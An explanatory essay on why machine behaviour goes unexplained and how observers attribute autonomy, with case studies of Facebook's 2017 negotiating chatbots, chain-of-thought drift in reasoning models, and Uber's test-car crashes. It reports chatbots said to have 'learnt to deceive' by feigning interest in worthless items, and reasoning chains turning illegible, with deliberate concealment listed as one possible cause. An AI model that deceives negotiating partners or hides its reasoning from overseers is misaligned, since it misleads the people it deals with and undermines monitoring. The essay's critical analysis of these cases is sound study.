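# Unexplained behaviour in autonomous systems and the attribution of autonomy

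## What counts as unexplained, and what counts as autonomous

Engineers call a machine or program autonomous if it carries out a task without a person directing each step. Robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis and share-trading programs are all autonomous in this sense. Many of these systems now use machine learning, in which a computer derives much of its procedure from examples, and they sometimes do things that surprise the people who built them. When nobody told a system to do something and its builders cannot explain why it did, observers often conclude that it acted by itself. This conclusion is an attribution of autonomy, a judgement that the system, and not its maker or user, is the source of what it did.

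Both halves of the inference are ambiguous. "Nobody can explain it" may mean that the public has no explanation, or that the designers have looked hard and found none. "By itself" may mean only that no human was steering at the time, or that the machine was following purposes of its own. People can easily go from the public's lack of an explanation to the conclusion that the machine had its own purposes.

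Alan Turing described a related difficulty in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", in a passage that *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes. He wrote that whether people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Two people might disagree about the same object because one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour. Turing was writing about intelligence rather than autonomy, but the difficulty applies to both. If an observer's judgement of a machine changes when the observer learns something and the machine stays the same, the judgement depended at least partly on the observer.

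### Who lacks the explanation

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance opacity. The usual starting point is a definition that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave in 2009 for computer simulations and that Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applied to machine learning. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the steps or states that someone could cite to explain the output. Read strictly, this definition makes a toaster opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. A looser version is more useful for judging surprising machines. It calls a system opaque to a person who cannot tell why it produced a given output. Both versions define opacity relative to a person, and Humphreys's also defines it relative to a time.

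Suppose an office block has a lift with a controller that the manufacturer trained on a year of records to keep waiting times short. At ten to nine on a Monday, a passenger gets in at the ground floor and presses 7. The lift stops at 4 and opens its doors onto an empty corridor.

A statement that a behaviour is unexplained is incomplete unless it specifies who lacks the explanation and when. Suppose a lift makes an unexpected stop at floor 4. The passenger doesn't know why. The building manager knows that the controller sometimes sends the lift to a floor before anyone there has called it, but not why it did so this time. A service engineer can download the log and see that nobody pressed a button on that floor and no sensor failed. The manufacturer's designers have the log, the training records and the controller itself, and within a few days they may find an explanation that nobody had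 when the lift stopped.

Zednik borrows a longer list of such people from Tomsett and colleagues, who illustrated it with a program that scores loan applications. Creators build the program, operators such as bank tellers feed it data and receive its scores, and executors use the scores to decide on loans. Decision-subjects are the applicants, data-subjects are the earlier borrowers whose records were used in training, and examiners audit the system for a regulator. The system can be opaque to some of these people and not to others, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls perspectival opacity. The same paper also describes a kind of ignorance that people choose, in which a scientist treats a model as a black box because its inner details do not matter for the purpose at hand. The building manager may have chosen this kind of ignorance too.

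### Which explanation is missing

People who ask why a machine did something can want different kinds of explanation. Zednik accepts that the same computer can be explained in physical terms (the magnetisation of its hardware), in mathematical terms (operations on strings of digits) or in terms of reasons (a string represents a goal). He considers all of these legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that by 2021 he had concluded that there are several black box problems rather than one.

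For machines that learn, three kinds of explanation matter most, and the lift can have any of them without the others.

A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts or computations produced the behaviour. For the lift, it would trace how the controller processed the clock reading and the passenger's weight to give floor 4 a higher score than floor 7.

A training explanation is an account of which data or rewards made the behaviour likely. The designers might find that the records contain a burst of calls from the fourth floor every Monday at ten to nine, when a weekly meeting there used to end, and that the meeting has since moved to another building.

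A reason explanation accounts for behaviour by the system's aims and beliefs. Here it would be that the lift was trying to keep waits short and believed somebody on floor 4 was about to call it. The manager could give the passenger this explanation on the spot, as a guess. Of the three explanations, only this one describes the lift as having aims, so anyone who accepts it literally has accepted most of what it takes to call the lift autonomous before hearing any argument for it.

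The designers in this story could find the training explanation within hours and never find the mechanistic one. If damp had shorted the call button on floor 4 instead, the engineer would have a complete mechanistic explanation, and there would be no training explanation to find. Few people would then still say that the lift had a mind of its own.

### Why designers can read every number and still not know

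Older lifts follow rules that a programmer wrote. One line might send the empty car back to the ground floor if no call arrives for two minutes. If a tenant asks why the car went down, the programmer can point to that line.

A neural network contains no such line. It consists of a great many simple calculating units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

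y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number. In the lift, the x's for the first layer would include the time of day and the load in the car, and the last layer would give a score for each floor. The weights start out more or less random, so the first scores are useless. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer in the records, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and goes on to the next example, often millions of times. Reinforcement learning is a variant of training for tasks with no recorded right answer. The network produces an action, a program scores the result, and the training makes actions more likely when a higher score follows them.

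Developers choose the type of network, the learning procedure and the material the network learns from. But as Zednik points out, they do not choose the final values of the weights, and in that sense they do not fully determine how the machine solves its problem.

Zednik notes that developers typically have access to the learned values, yet are often the first to ask for a further explanation. They can learn very little from a single weight of 0.37 between two units, because its effect depends on what arrives at that unit and on all the other weights, and because f is usually nonlinear, so the contributions do not simply add up. Many networks also form representations of abstract features of their data that do not map neatly onto individual weights. A designer looking for whatever in the lift controller corresponds to "Monday meeting on 4" may find it spread across thousands of numbers, none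 of which represents the meeting by itself. Knowing that such a representation exists and what activates it would explain more than a list of every weight.

Turing (1950) expected that the teacher of a learning machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still being able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. So people can sometimes predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. The lift's designers, for example, may be able to forecast the average wait quite accurately but be unable to explain why the lift made a particular stop.

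Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when somebody with enough skill or time could understand it, but it has too many weights to go through, or its developers will retrain it before anyone finishes. It is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their claim about opacity in principle is less secure, because one of their grounds for it is that the relevant mathematics may not yet be known, and further research might close that gap. Humphreys had a similar category for elements that a person cannot possibly know, but as Zednik reads him, this impossibility is practical and depends on time, money and computing power,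 so better tools would reduce the number of such elements.

Wood and Rebera also write that learning systems have "self-determined" a portion of their programs. But a written program adjusts that portion during training, following a rule that the developers picked, so this description of training doesn't establish that the systems are autonomous. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wood and Rebera deny that machines can be said to decide, choose or act at all.

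### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, use simple examples to work out what engineers mean by "autonomous". A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no human help while it runs, yet hardly anyone would call it autonomous, because the programmer fixed every step in advance. Another program buys shares in whichever company comes out best on a list of criteria. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user, and another version breaks the tie with a random number. The second version is more autonomous because what it does depends on conditions at the time it runs and no human steps in. Autonomy comes in degrees. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor has more of it than one on a timer, and a watering robot that moves from garden to garden has more still.

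Self-governance is a stronger property than autonomous operation, because a self-governing system acts on aims or reasons of its own. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces the difference to Greek, since "autonomy" contains the word for law, while "automaton" means only something that moves of itself. Philosophers have accordingly reserved "autonomous" for beings that can prescribe the rules they act on. Spiegel doubts that the boundary is sharp, since a learning algorithm runs more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does. That comparison seems right, but it shows only that the algorithm operates more autonomously. Whether a system that operates autonomously enough would have aims of its own needs a separate argument.

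Johnson and Verdicchio complain that the public hears the strong meaning of "autonomy" when engineers intend the weak one. They write that people who do not know how computers work, when told that a machine has autonomy, imagine an entity with free will and interests of its own. They assert this without citing a survey. Some engineers also distrust the word. The engineering body SAE International avoids it in J3016, its standard defining the levels of driving automation. The section *7.1.1 Autonomous*, as reproduced on a Tesla owners' forum, calls the word a misnomer because even the most advanced driving systems are not "self-governing" and run on algorithms and users' commands. Nicols, who spoke for the standard in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), gave the same reason. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies put the word in quotation marks on the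 cover of *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018).

Autonomous operation tends to produce surprises because owners don't watch the machine. People buy a watering robot so that they don't have to watch it, and as a result they don't know which garden it is in. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute the unpredictability of such machines to people not knowing the input, the function inside the machine, or the millisecond at which a random-number generator started. They add that hardware and programming limit the surprises. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may turn left or right unexpectedly, but nobody needs to worry that it will climb the wall. Such limits are much less reassuring for a program that can type any command into a computer, because its designers gave it one very general means of acting and could not list in advance everything it might do.

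Opacity and autonomous operation can also occur separately. The moisture-sensing sprinkler runs without supervision and is easy to understand. Wood and Rebera describe the opposite case, an opaque camera system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. No one can say why it flagged him, but a guard checks the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. If engineers build the same recogniser into a weapon that fires without approval, it is no more opaque than before, but the same unexplained error may kill him because no guard checks it first.

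### Ways of predicting a machine, and whose question it is

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three stances for predicting a machine's behaviour, using a chess computer as his example. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its material state and the laws of nature. This is impractical for a whole game but works for "it won't work, it isn't plugged in". From the design stance, one predicts what it will do from what its builders designed it to do, assuming nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and desires and works out the most rational move given those. Dennett remarked that the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope against them was the intentional stance. He called a system intentional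 if ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains and predicts what it does, without claiming that it really has beliefs. He also thought the choice of stance depended on a person's role, with an opponent taking the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance.

Whether unexplained behaviour is evidence of autonomy also depends on who cannot explain it. The passenger's failure to explain the stop at 4 is very weak evidence about the lift, since most passengers could not explain a lift that ran on relays and written rules either. The designers' failure is stronger evidence if they have gone through the log, the training records and the network, because they have ruled out the shorted button and the mistyped rule and know roughly what is left. They can then ask whether what is left gives any support to calling the lift an agent. The passenger, who has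 not ruled out those faults, is not yet in a position to address that question.

The two also want an answer for different purposes. The passenger has to decide whether to stay in the car, and perhaps whom to complain to. "It thought someone was waiting" may be enough for deciding whether to stay. The designers need to know what to change so that it doesn't happen again. Unlike the passenger, they also have an interest in the verdict, because if the lift is the source of what it did, the manufacturer appears not to be. That thought lies behind what lawyers and philosophers call the responsibility gap, the claim that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does when nobody could predict it. Johnson and Verdicchio call the habit of mind that makes the thought come easily "sociotechnical blindness", which means losing sight of the people who chose the goals, the training and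 the setting. A passenger who has never met those people has some excuse for this that the designers, who made those choices, lack.

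## Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook's artificial intelligence laboratory published an experiment on teaching chatbots to bargain. In some of the training runs the chatbots stopped writing readable English. By the end of July news outlets in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut the chatbots down because they had invented their own language. The researchers knew the reason for the unreadable English before any newspaper wrote about it, but they published no test of whether the odd messages meant anything.

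### Books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, used a game in which two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Both see the whole pool, but each has a private list of what the items are worth. The pool is worth 10 points in total to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. They exchange typed messages until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the split, and if the two entries differ, both score 0. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score 0.

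The researchers first collected 5,808 dialogues by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play the game against each other. The human pairs reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average.

A neural network then learned to imitate these people. It took in one player's values and the conversation so far, and assigned a probability to each possible next word. Training at this stage raised the probability of the word the person had actually written, and did not depend on the points the network won. The resulting chatbot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily when bargaining.

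In the second stage the researchers used reinforcement learning. The chatbot held 4,086 simulated conversations with another chatbot, and after each one a program adjusted the first chatbot's weights according to its score.

### The credit for each word

The score arrives only once, at the end of a conversation, but the chatbot produces its messages one word at a time. The training procedure therefore has to divide the credit among the words. Lewis and colleagues print their formula with a sum over all the chatbot's words, and the term for a single word is

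credit = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the chatbot's score in that conversation and μ is the running average of its scores. T is the length of the conversation, t is the position of the word in it, and γ is a constant, 0.95, that gives later words more credit. If the chatbot scores 8 when its average is 5, a word five steps from the end receives a credit of 0.95⁵ × (8 − 5), or about 2.3. If the chatbot had scored 3, the same word would have received about −1.5. A positive credit makes the chatbot more likely to produce that word again in a similar situation, and a negative credit makes it less likely.

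The formula uses the score and the word's position, but not the word itself. "Hats" in a grammatical sentence gets 2.3, and so does the fourth "me" in a row. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave this as the cause in an interview with the magazine Fast Co. Design, quoted by Snopes, saying "there was no reward to sticking to English language".

When English is not rewarded, whether a chatbot drifts away from it depends partly on the chatbot it is trained with. Suppose a chatbot happens to repeat a word, as in "balls balls to me", and the conversation goes well. Training makes that string slightly more likely. If the other chatbot is a fixed copy trained only on human dialogues, it will reply erratically to such unfamiliar strings, so over many conversations ordinary English tends to earn more reward. If training also updates the other chatbot, it adapts to whatever it receives, and the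 two can settle on habits that work between them but that no person shares. Later accidental changes then build on those habits.

Lewis and colleagues report in a single sentence that updating both chatbots "led to divergence from human language". They give no measurements of it, so this step-by-step mechanism is an inference from their set-up. Researchers now call this language drift, the loss of ordinary grammar or meaning when a language model's training rewards only success at a task.

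The paper describes two remedies. The researchers kept the second chatbot fixed as the imitation model from the first stage. After every four reinforcement updates, they also made one update that rewarded imitation of the human dialogues. This second remedy supplies what the formula omits, because an imitation update raises the probability of a word only if a person wrote it.

### What the finished chatbots could do

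Lewis and colleagues also changed how the chatbot chose its messages, using a method they call rollouts. The chatbot generates ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the candidate with the best average result. They tested four versions of the chatbot, first against the imitation model and then against people who were told that the other player was human. Each pair of scores in the table gives the chatbot's average, then its opponent's, with failed negotiations counted as 0.

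| Version | Score against the imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods won about twice as many points as the imitation model when the two negotiated with each other. Against people, it came out only slightly ahead, and more than two in five negotiations failed. Its conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and it tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly. The imitation model usually gave in to this, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

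Lewis and colleagues claim in their introduction that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with humans, but their figures only partly support this. The chatbot's average score against people was 4.7 with imitation and 4.3 with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning did better only when failed negotiations are left out (6.4 versus 6.2) or when the chatbot's score is measured relative to the human player's.

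The researchers also measured how far each version had moved from human language. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts what a person will write next, so a lower figure means a closer match to people. It was 5.47 for the imitation model and 5.86 after reinforcement learning, a rise of about 7%. The researchers also had each version rank 2,083 human messages and noted the position of the one a person had actually sent. Its average position was 522 for the imitation model and 518 after reinforcement learning, but it worsened to 844 with rollouts and 860 with both methods. Lewis and colleagues caution that a worse figure may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. This seems likely for rollouts, which only choose among messages the model has already generated.

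The chatbots Facebook presented to the public in June 2017 wrote ordinary English. Few of the people who bargained with them appeared to realise they were dealing with a machine.

### "Learnt to deceive"

The designers used the strongest language about minds. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "have *learnt to deceive*" just by pursuing their goals, although nobody had designed them to. In the example they print, the pool contains four books and a ball, all worth nothing to the chatbot, and two hats worth 5 points each to it. The chatbot first offers the human the ball in exchange for everything else. When the human refuses, it asks for only the hats and gives up the books too, scoring the full 10 points. The researchers describe this as feigning interest in something worthless in order to "compromise" on it later.

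That is a reason explanation, but Lewis and colleagues could have given another kind. People in the human dialogues were generally honest, so the imitation model rates a misleading message as unlikely, but rollouts select whichever message led to the most points in simulation. An inflated opening demand risks little and leaves room to retreat. A fixed habit of asking for nearly everything first would have produced the same dialogue. Lewis and colleagues say that deceit "requires hypothesising the other agent's beliefs", but they show only that the network can predict the other player's next words. They report "numerous cases" of deceit without giving a count, and they do not compare the rate with that of the imitation model.

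Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, the blog post that introduced the work on 14 June, described the tactic as one the bot had "discovered". It also said of the abandoned runs that "the agents developed their own language for negotiating", whereas the paper had said only that the messages diverged from human language. These writers could explain the behaviour because they knew the reward, the data and the selection rule, but they still wrote about the chatbots in terms of goals and discoveries. This suggests that people use such language even when they have another explanation.

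### Bob and Alice in the newspapers

Adrienne LaFrance published the famous transcript, in which two chatbots called Bob and Alice exchange what looks like nonsense, in The Atlantic on 20 June. Her article, which Nextgov reprinted as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), presents it as an example of a negotiation that Facebook had observed. The transcript does not appear in the paper or the blog post. In its twelve messages, Bob mostly writes variations on "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of full stops. Alice writes "balls have zero" followed by "to me" eight times. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal.

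Early coverage was fairly mild. The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), published on 19 June, qualified its headline with "well, kinda" and called the result mostly gibberish. Fast Co. Design followed on 14 July with interviews and two lines of the transcript, one of them slightly miscopied. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces what happened next. Elon Musk warned American governors about artificial intelligence on 15 July, and he and Mark Zuckerberg argued about it in public ten days later. On 29 July the website Inquisitr used the transcript for a story about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. Tech Times took the story from Inquisitr on 30 July, the Indian news agency IANS took it from Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took it from IANS. IANS also dated the experiment to a few days after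 the Musk and Zuckerberg quarrel, although Facebook had published the work six weeks before.

British newspapers picked up the story on 1 August. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) lists the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph. The Sun quoted the robotics professor Kevin Warwick as saying, "We do not know what these bots are saying," a comment that IBTimes' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* repeats. He added that military robots talking in this way could be lethal. The Facebook chatbots could only submit a division of imaginary hats, though his worry is reasonable for machines that can act in the world and exchange messages no person can read.

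Corrections appeared almost as quickly as the alarming reports. McKay (2017), in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*, had rejected the story on the technology site Gizmodo by 31 July. The same day, Batra wrote on Facebook that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible". According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), he added that research on programs that invent their own languages was a well-established field with publications going back decades. He also objected to the words "shut down". In Netimperative's version of his post, he argued that if changing the settings of an experiment counted as shutting down AI, every researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a computer.

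Batra was right about the motive, but the headlines had some basis. His colleague Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. He also said that when the bots failed to use English words as people do, "we stopped those experiments". The Independent kept the headline *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) but later added a note that the researchers had abandoned the experiment because the programs were not doing the required work, not out of fear.

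Some of the corrections introduced new errors. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) said that Facebook had found and fixed "a software bug". Lewis described no bug to Snopes. The researchers had rewarded the chatbots only for reaching their goal, and the code worked as written. An IANS report of 2 August, carried by Business Standard (2017), quoted Batra's complaint and then repeated the claim that the bots had created an entirely new language "without human input". But the researchers had chosen the reward, collected the dialogues and decided to update both chatbots at once.

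Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told The Register that the bots were no more sentient than a bowl of noodles. He partly blamed the way large corporate laboratories advertise their results. Facebook had published the phrase about the agents' own language before any journalist used it, which supports his criticism.

### Whether the messages meant anything

The training explanation shows why the chatbots were free to leave English, but not whether "to me to me to me" conveyed anything to the other chatbot. Batra suggested to Fast Co. Design that such repetition might have meaning. If a bot says "the" five times, the other could take this to mean five copies of an item. This was an illustration rather than a finding about Bob and Alice, and it fits their transcript badly. Alice repeats "to me" eight times in some messages and seven in others, while a pool in the published game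 never holds more than seven items in total. Lewis was more guarded and told Snopes that the bots had a simple language "in some sense".

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the strings looked like what Google Translate then produced from nonsense input. He was asked whether this was something like a new human language, and answered in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) that it probably was not, "though there's not enough information available to tell". His caution was fair because the printed transcript leaves out the size of the pool, both sets of values and the final split.

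Facebook's remark that such conversations sometimes ended in deals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the chatbots might have matched out of habit. Two chatbots that entered splits at random would rarely match, since there are 24 ways to divide two books, one hat and three balls. But if both had learned in training that Alice gets the balls and Bob gets everything else, they would enter the same split whatever messages they exchanged, even if they exchanged none.

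Researchers who study codes that machines develop among themselves have since worked out ways to tell these possibilities apart. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student who had told The Register in 2017 that such codes were a "very general phenomenon", published *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* in 2019. His co-authors included Yann Dauphin, who had also worked on the Facebook paper. A sender shows what they call positive signalling if its messages vary with what it has observed or is about to do. A receiver shows positive listening if the messages change how it acts. To test Alice's signalling, one would change only her values and check whether her messages change in a regular way. To test Bob's listening, one would replace one of Alice's messages with one from another game and check whether his reply or the final split changes.

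A code can pass the first test and fail the second. Lowe and his colleagues trained agents on small games in which each could send a message before moving, and found cases where the messages reliably predicted the sender's next move but had no effect on the other agent. Somebody who studied only the transcripts would have concluded that the agents were communicating. Testing for an effect requires changing the messages while the system is running. Newspaper readers in 2017 had no access to Facebook's system, so they could not determine whether the bots were communicating. Facebook's researchers had access but no reason to pursue the question, because they wanted bots that could talk to people.

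### Drift after 2017

Later researchers looked for better ways to keep a model's language from drifting. In a 2019 study of translation programs that had to work together, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela got the best results by combining a reward for fluent English with a requirement that the sentences match the right pictures. The pictures matter because a model's sentences can stay grammatical while its words change meaning. Developers now commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty constrains the language continuously, whereas Lewis and colleagues did so after every fourth update.

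The problem returned on a larger scale with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long text, the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and typically base the reward on the answer. As in the Facebook formula, the words before the answer then get credit for the result, whether or not anyone could read them.

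The direction of drift depends on what the model learned earlier. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes models that are asked questions in other languages but increasingly reason in English as training continues and their scores rise. English dominates the text most of these models first learned from. Prompts that force a model to reason in the user's language make the reasoning easier for that user to check, but reduce accuracy somewhat. Training that leaves the wording free can therefore lead to a widely read language as well as to a private code.

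In other cases the text becomes hard for anyone to read. In 2025 Arun Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. All except the Claude models sometimes produced illegible chains of thought, but they returned to readable text for the final answer. One chain of thought, on a question about bromobenzene, began in plain English and later contained phrases such as "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D". Illegible text was more common towards the end of a chain and on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote this way, which points to reinforcement learning as the cause.

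Jose then asked whether the illegible text helped the model answer, a question one could also have asked about Bob and Alice's messages. He cut QwQ's chains of thought at the point where they became hard to read and made the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers rose by 36%. He also drew 100 answers from QwQ to every question and found almost no correlation between the legibility of a chain and whether its answer was right (r = 0.061).

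The second result counts against the idea that the model had found a more powerful language than English, because illegible chains should then have done better. The first is harder to interpret, because cutting a chain where it becomes illegible also removes any readable steps after that point and the end of the work, so the model may have had less reasoning to use. Replacing only the strange words with random ones would be a cleaner test. Jose's preferred explanation is "vestigial reasoning". Training rewards whole chains that end in a correct answer, so it also reinforces words that carry no argument but happen to move the model on to its next step.

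*Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* lists six further possible causes that could operate together, including a better language, natural drift, deliberate concealment, and "spandrels", which are by-products of training that serve no purpose. Experiments show how easily by-products can arise. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from autumn 2025, trained small models on mathematics. In several set-ups, the models reached high accuracy and also used nonsensical words, especially when the researchers made word choice more random during training. A reader of the write-up reported similar gibberish after penalising a model for reasoning at more or less than a set length, but he had deleted the logs.

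The best-known odd text comes from OpenAI's model o3, whose chains of thought contain runs such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Researchers disagree about what it shows. Some think it is an accident of one company's training, because they have read hundreds of chains from other developers' models and found nothing so strange. Some of them also doubt Jose's results for DeepSeek's models, whose chains they find perfectly readable in ordinary use. Others reply that developers often train the chain of thought to be readable without announcing it, so a readable chain is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does on its own. One researcher who has studied o3 from before its safety training adds that most of the repetition appeared during that later training. The earlier text repeated itself less, but its words had already moved away from their usual meanings. The dispute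 is hard for outsiders to settle, because they would need a record of what each developer rewarded.

DeepSeek's V3.2 shows that writing can look efficient without being so. Its developers penalise long chains of thought, and late in a chain the model drops verbs and shortens names, writing "Dg" for "Dog". But the model processes text as tokens, the chunks into which software splits it, and "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model appears to be imitating the way people write hurried notes rather than developing a compressed language.

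The reasoning of some newer models is no easier to read. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's chain of thought were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. OpenAI published these figures in the model's system card in February 2026. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

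## Uber's test cars in San Francisco and Tempe, 2016 to 2018

In December 2016, one of the ride-hailing company Uber's self-driving test cars ran a red light in San Francisco. Uber blamed a human driver, but a newspaper later reported that the company's own documents contradicted this. Fifteen months later, another Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash almost step by step. In both cities, an employee was sitting behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

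### The red light in San Francisco

Uber began offering rides in its self-driving cars in San Francisco on 14 December 2016. That day a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of them running a red light outside the city's Museum of Modern Art. Uber said that "this incident was due to human error", that it had suspended the driver and that the car had no passengers (Worland, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*). It added that such incidents were why it believed in building self-driving cars.

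Ten weeks later the New York Times published another account in *Uber lawsuit highlights the rush to conquer driverless cars* (Issac and Wakabayashi, 2017). Two Uber employees, who spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, said the car had been driving itself. Internal documents the newspaper had seen supported them. The mapping programs in Uber's cars had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the San Francisco area, and "in this case, the car went through a red light".

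Other outlets exaggerated the story. Morris (2017), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*, reported six unrecognised traffic lights as at least six missed red ones, though the Times had described only one car going through a red light. A program can also fail to recognise a light while it is green, without any consequence.

Uber answered the Times report with a statement, printed by the local news site SFist, that its technology had "required human intervention" and that the operator "had time to intervene, but failed to take over before crossing the stop line". In December Uber had mentioned only the operator, but it now conceded that the software was in control as the car approached the line. The statement is compatible with the Times report, since the software could have missed the light and the operator could then have failed to brake.

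The taxi's video showed a car running a light, but not who or what was driving it. If the Times was right, some people at Uber had a written explanation that the public lacked. The syndicated report gives no date for the documents, so Uber may not have had them yet when it blamed the driver. The explanation identified the part of the system that had failed, but not why the mapping programs missed those six lights and recognised others.

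Uber had put the cars on the road without a state permit. California soon revoked the registrations of 16 of them, and Uber moved the programme to Arizona, according to CNET's *Report contradicts Uber's explanation of robocar red light slip* (2017).

### The last seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, some way from the nearest pedestrian crossing. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed her at 39 mph. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

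The car's footage seemed to support her account, because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. But the camera made the street look darker than it was. When police repeated the approach four nights later, an officer at the wheel could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. This comes from the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), published 20 months after the crash. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Uber gave it the car's recorded data, including a playback of what the sensors had registered.

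The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" and then predicted where it would go. The table, condensed from the NTSB's timeline, gives the label and the prediction for Herzberg at each stage.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
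|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Not moving, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
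| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software tracked Herzberg continuously but repeatedly discarded its record of her movement. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before the impact the software always predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane.

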